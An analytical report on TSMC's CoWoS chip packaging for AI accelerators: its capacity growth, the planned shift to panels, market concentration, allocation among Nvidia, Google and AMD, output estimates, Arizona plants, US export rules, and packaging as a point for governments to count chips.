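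When analysts asked about EMIB-T in July 2026, Wei said the technology looked good and that he hoped it would succeed and take some of the load off TSMC. His reason was commercial, since TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and can still make the processors that Intel packages. If such a processor would otherwise wait for CoWoS, TSMC gains a wafer sale and loses only packaging work it had no capacity to do.

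This reasoning holds only while packaging limits the customer more than wafer supply does. If TSMC has no more 3-nanometre wafers to sell, extra packaging at Intel will not raise TSMC's wafer sales.

A Bank of America analyst raised the longer-term risk that customers who get used to Intel's packaging might later buy its wafers too. Wei replied that the two businesses are separate, since otherwise ASE would also be a competitor in wafers. The comparison with ASE is weak, because Intel makes advanced processors and ASE doesn't. Wei made a better argument on the same call when he said that changing to a new chip manufacturer takes about five years of design, testing and expansion. A successful packaging order could still give Intel a chance to start that process.

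By October, Wei was emphasizing TSMC's lead more. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the call, reports him saying that TSMC was making 5-reticle packages in volume and that he believed no other company could do so. An analyst asked whether TSMC would take over the work if a competitor failed to deliver. Wei did not answer directly, but said the priority was getting customers' products to market.

### From round wafers to panels

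TSMC's planned larger packages will be increasingly awkward to make on round wafers. The company already produces 5.5-reticle packages in volume and plans 9.5-reticle packages with room for at least twelve HBM stacks in 2027, then 14-reticle packages in 2028. Only three square 14-reticle interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer, as calculated earlier.

CoPoS, or chip-on-panel-on-substrate, replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel. Trade reports put the first panels at 310 by 310 mm, with about 36% more area than a wafer. With a 3 mm unusable rim, a panel holds 16 square interposers of 5.5 reticles each, compared with 10 on a wafer.

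For an interposer of 14 reticles, the panel's advantage over a wafer depends on the interposer's shape. The panel holds four squares of 109.6 mm, one more than a wafer. It holds six rectangles of 100 by 120 mm, in two rows of three, while a wafer holds three. These rectangles cover 75% of the panel and 51% of the wafer. To gain much from the larger panel, designers therefore need to choose package dimensions that suit it.

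Wei gave cost and capacity as the reasons for developing CoPoS. In April 2026, he said that TSMC was building a pilot line and expected production "a couple of years later". In July, he said that the alternative to CoWoS needed about another year to mature before customers could use it in production. These answers suggest that the technology will be ready in mid-2027 and reach volume production in 2028 at the earliest.

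The new format also has technical problems. Large packages warp more easily, and in April Wei called mechanical stress a very tough challenge. TSMC also has to replace or adapt machines designed for round wafers and show that panels can match the yields of CoWoS. Wei said large CoWoS packages would remain the main supply until then.

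## Packaging as a chokepoint for AI compute

A chokepoint is a production step that is essential, that few firms can carry out, and that newcomers take a long time to copy. CoWoS meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

In practice, large AI accelerators need CoWoS or similar packaging, because HBM needs an interposer or embedded silicon bridges. The packaging doesn't have to be TSMC's. Designers can leave HBM out, but then they need many more chips. Groq, for example, designed a processor that keeps the model's parameters in 230 megabytes of memory on the die. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 305 of these processors, while a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM can hold it.

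Copying CoWoS takes years, but probably fewer than copying a leading chipmaking process. In July 2026, Wei said that TSMC needs five to seven years to take a process such as A14, due in 2028, from development through building capacity to volume production. TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in one year, though expanding a working process is easier than starting one. SPIL had small lines for similar packaging before 2017. Although Intel had years of experience with embedded bridges, trade reports in late 2025 still named only potential outside customers for its EMIB-T packaging.

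### How concentrated the packaging is

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the steps of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu took TSMC's share of CoWoS-type packaging, about 90%, from a 2025 TrendForce estimate. That share alone contributes about 8,100 points, and the other suppliers could add at most about 100.

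| Step | Largest supplier | Its share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-type packaging | TSMC | About 90% | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | 85 to 95% | 7,200 to 9,000 |
| HBM | SK Hynix | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | About 10,000 |

For leading-edge wafers, Akimitsu gives Taiwan's 92% share of production but no company index. The range in the table is the square of the shares that Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes for TSMC at 5 nanometres and below.

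The figure for packaging depends on what counts as a competing product. CoWoS is TSMC's own brand, so a market defined as CoWoS alone would be close to a monopoly by definition. Including every kind of advanced packaging would make the market look much less concentrated. As a partial check, Morgan Stanley's forecast of Nvidia's 2026 supply has TSMC providing 510,000 of 595,000 wafers, or 86%, which gives a concentration index of about 7,400. The 90% figure is plausible, but it is one firm's estimate for one year.

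Wafers and packaging are about equally concentrated, but packaging ran short first because it had fewer users outside AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87% of CoWoS capacity and about 90% of HBM in 2025, but only about 10% of advanced wafers. (A second Epoch AI estimate, which uses a different period for supply, gives over 90% of CoWoS and about 12% of wafers.) Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that AI companies short of wafers could outbid phone and PC makers. They could not do this for CoWoS, because almost all of it already went to AI. Their advantage in wafers is shrinking as AI chips move to 3 nanometres and take up more of the supply.

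TSMC's monopoly on CoWoS gives it more leverage through supply than through price. Akimitsu notes that a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Epoch AI puts the four designers' spending on CoWoS in 2025 at $8.3 billion out of $52.1 billion for all chip components, or 16%. If TSMC raised CoWoS prices by 20%, the increase rumoured in October 2026, the components would cost about 3% more. If TSMC stopped packaging, its customers could not use the dies and memory they had.

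### Who received the capacity

TSMC doesn't publish how much packaging each customer gets. Epoch AI estimates this from chip sales and inventories, and its figures for Nvidia and AMD are close to JP Morgan's.

| Designer | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 | Change | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 187,000 wafers | 377,000 | +102% | 192,000 in 2024 |
| Google | 51,000 | 81,000 | +59% | 70,000, then 96,000 (all of Broadcom) |
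| AMD | 49,000 | 55,000 | +12% | 45,000, then 52,000 |

Broadcom helps Google develop its TPU accelerators and also works for other companies, which may explain JP Morgan's higher figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of all CoWoS capacity rose from 53.4% in 2024 to 58.5% in 2025. In 2025, Google had about 13%, AMD 8.6% and Amazon roughly 7%.

The figures don't establish that Nvidia crowded out AMD, because they measure the packaging capacity each company used rather than the amount it requested. Epoch AI notes that AMD also faced weaker than expected demand for its MI325X and export controls that disrupted sales of its MI308X.

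Nvidia also used scarce packaging for chips it could not sell immediately. In April 2025, export restrictions left it with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, that it could not sell. At the end of that year, it reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock. Both chips belong to the Hopper generation, and about 30 Hopper packages fit on a wafer. At a yield of 97%, these roughly 1.35 million chips took up about 46,000 wafers, more than four-fifths of what AMD used in 2025.

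Customers book capacity long before they need it, because TSMC bases its expansion on their product plans for several years ahead. A company that can commit early to large volumes therefore influences how much capacity TSMC builds and for which version of CoWoS. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers went further for memory and offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

TSMC chose not to let prices decide who got the capacity. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers could not survive such an increase and he did not want to force them out of the market. Because prices are below what some buyers would pay, TSMC has to decide how much capacity each one gets. Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) said the company was asserting its bargaining power more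 openly by October.

Wei denied in April that TSMC has favourites among its customers, according to Ground News' *TSMC Chairman C.C. Wei Denies Customer Favoritism Regarding Tight 1Q26 Capacity* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this without knowing what each customer ordered. The denial may well be true, but equal treatment could still hurt a small company. If TSMC filled 90% of every order, a start-up that needed 1,000 wafers for its only product would be 100 short, with no older product to take capacity from.

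The cloud companies Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's accelerators, but they also compete with Nvidia for packaging because they design accelerators of their own. Using in-house chips can save them Nvidia's profit margin, but they still depend on TSMC, which helps explain the interest in Intel's EMIB-T packaging.

### Estimating chip output from packaging

Nearly every high-end accelerator uses CoWoS packaging, so researchers can estimate how many accelerators TSMC's customers make from the number of wafers TSMC packages. To estimate one customer's annual output, they multiply its share of monthly wafer capacity by 12, by the number of packages per wafer and by the yield.

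For Nvidia in 2025, the midpoints of Epoch AI's capacity estimates are 37,500 wafers a month at the start of the year and 70,000 at the end, for an average of 53,750. Assume 15 Blackwell packages per wafer and a yield of 90%, and take Epoch AI's share of 58.5%:

53,750 × 12 × 15 × 0.90 × 0.585 ≈ 5.1 million accelerators

A common mistake is to use the year-end capacity of 70,000 wafers a month, which gives an answer of 6.6 million, 30% too high.

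Even 5.1 million is an upper bound on the Blackwell chips that Nvidia could have sold that year from TSMC's lines, because some of the wafers carried Hopper chips and machines stand idle when memory or substrates are late. Packaging also starts about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so much of the work in November and December is on chips sold the next year. The figure is not an upper bound on all of Nvidia's accelerators, because a wafer holds twice as many Hopper packages and outside companies also package some chips. It also can't be used to confirm Epoch AI's sales figures, because Epoch AI used them to calculate the 58.5%.

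The method works best when packaging is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83 to 86% in the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose to 97% by the end of that year. Epoch AI concludes that memory had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck.

But Wei still described packaging as very tight in October 2025. Part of the explanation may be that CoWoS-L was scarce while some CoWoS-S lines had room. The unassigned 14 to 17% also includes chips for companies Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI assumes capacity grew in a straight line between year-end estimates, so a delay in installing machines would look like spare capacity. The rise in HBM use is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for spare CoWoS capacity is weaker.

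Longer-term forecasts use packaging growth instead of a count of chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, assumed that production of AI processors would grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with recent growth in CoWoS and with plans for HBM. Its median estimate was that by 2030 there would be enough manufacturing capacity for one AI company to obtain and use about 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Much of this range comes from the growth assumption, since over six years 30% annual growth multiplies output by about 5 and 100% multiplies it by 64.

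Epoch AI expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to be about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and cited TSMC's plan to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. At that rate, capacity would have reached about 54,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 87,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's later estimates are 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. TSMC beat its plan, but growth stayed within Epoch AI's range of 30 to 100% a year.

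Epoch AI was less accurate about what would limit production. It thought wafers were unlikely to be the main constraint, but by January 2026 Wei was saying that they were. It had mentioned that AI chips might come to dominate TSMC's most advanced processes, but left this out of its main forecast. A forecast based on one bottleneck can predict its growth correctly and still overestimate the number of finished chips.

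### Arizona wafers and Taiwanese packaging

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's factory in Arizona. The dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, because TSMC had no CoWoS lines in the United States.

Flying Arizona's wafers to Taiwan for packaging is not very inconvenient for TSMC. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams and, at Epoch AI's estimate for the 5-nanometre family, costs around $17,500, so air freight adds almost nothing to its cost. The engineers, machines and substrate suppliers are already in Taiwan. The case for packaging in Arizona is mainly about security, because a war or blockade that closed Taiwan's packaging plants would also leave no way to turn Arizona's AI wafers into accelerators.

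Amkor began building a packaging and test campus in Arizona in October 2025. It planned to invest $7 billion in two phases and start production in early 2028, and it had already agreed with TSMC to offer CoWoS there. TSMC had announced two Arizona packaging plants of its own in March 2025. In July 2026, it added $100 billion for more chip factories and packaging plants in the state, raising its planned investment there to $265 billion. Wei expected the new money to pay for at least four plants, counting both kinds, but gave no firm schedule.

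Taiwan will remain the centre of this work for years. TSMC said on the same call that it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there. By October it was also studying sites in Texas, 张 reports. But Wei has warned that fully serving American customers will take a very long time, according to SemiWiki (2026). American packaging plants would also need memory dies from abroad. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, but it makes the dies in South Korea.

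### Export rules and China's own packaging

Since October 2022, the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, regardless of who packages them. In December 2024, it extended the requirement to HBM sold on its own. The requirement covers HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. Once HBM is packaged with a processor, the rules for processors apply instead.

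A January 2025 rule gave packaging companies a role in enforcement. It followed the discovery that Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator contained dies that TSMC had made for another Chinese company. A chip manufacturer sees only the die, while the packaging company also knows how many dies are combined and whether HBM sits beside them. Manufacturers had to presume that logic dies made at 16 nanometres or finer were for restricted AI chips, unless the designer was on an approved list or a trusted packager confirmed that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

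The United States later allowed some sales of the H200 to China, on conditions that also involve packaging. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters have to show that such sales won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. A million new H200s would use about 34,000 CoWoS wafers, or 5% of the 2025 supply, but much of that would be CoWoS-S capacity that can't be used for Blackwell chips without new tools. Memory is a stronger concern, because a million H200s contain 141 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 730,000 B200s. Selling H200s already in Nvidia's stock would use no new packaging or memory capacity.

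Chinese companies can package AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B has four HBM stacks beside its processor, and companies including SJ Semiconductor and JCET offer packaging on interposers. Little is known publicly about their yields, and nothing suggests that they can match TSMC's largest packages. Huawei did, however, depend on foreign companies for HBM and for some of its processor dies.

The rush for memory before the December 2024 rule supports the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies that month, enough for 1.75 million Ascend 910Bs at four stacks each. Buyers would have had little reason to stockpile on this scale unless they expected to have the processors and packaging needed to use the memory. In the following quarter, the share of HBM that Epoch AI could not assign to the four American designers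 fell from 36% to 15%.

### Packaging as a point of control

Some researchers think governments could use the AI supply chain to monitor or restrict AI development. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that computing power is easier to govern than other inputs because it is detectable and countable, suppliers can withhold it, and few companies produce it. Packaging fits this description. Outside China, a handful of companies package nearly all high-end accelerators, and they know how many they make, for whom, and with how much memory. With their cooperation, a government could count the chips before they leave the factory, which is much easier than finding them later in data centres around the world.

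Packaging is harder to withhold from a determined country than extreme-ultraviolet lithography. The wires on a silicon interposer are some 60 times wider than the finest lines that ASML's standard extreme-ultraviolet machines can print, so older lithography machines can make them, and many companies sell the other equipment. A country without CoWoS mostly has to improve its yields and build more production lines, while money alone may not make up for a lack of extreme-ultraviolet machines for a decade or more.

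Akimitsu treats packaging as a step with few or no ready substitutes, but the same analysis gives reason to doubt that this will last. It distinguishes mineral concentration caused by geology from concentration caused by where companies built their refineries, and argues that industrial policy can change the latter. TSMC's lead in packaging is entirely of the second kind. An incumbent refiner can also cut its prices until new refineries fail, but TSMC has less reason to do this to packaging rivals because it already has more orders than it can fill. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel's EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) reports speculation that Samsung as well as Intel could gain from the overflow.

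Restricting lithography machines and HBM is therefore a better way to block a rival, while packaging plants are a better place to count chips and check what they contain. Even that use depends on the industry staying small, because each new plant in Arizona, and each customer that moves to Intel or ASE, gives inspectors one more place to watch. The same changes also make the supply of accelerators less vulnerable to a disaster in Taiwan.
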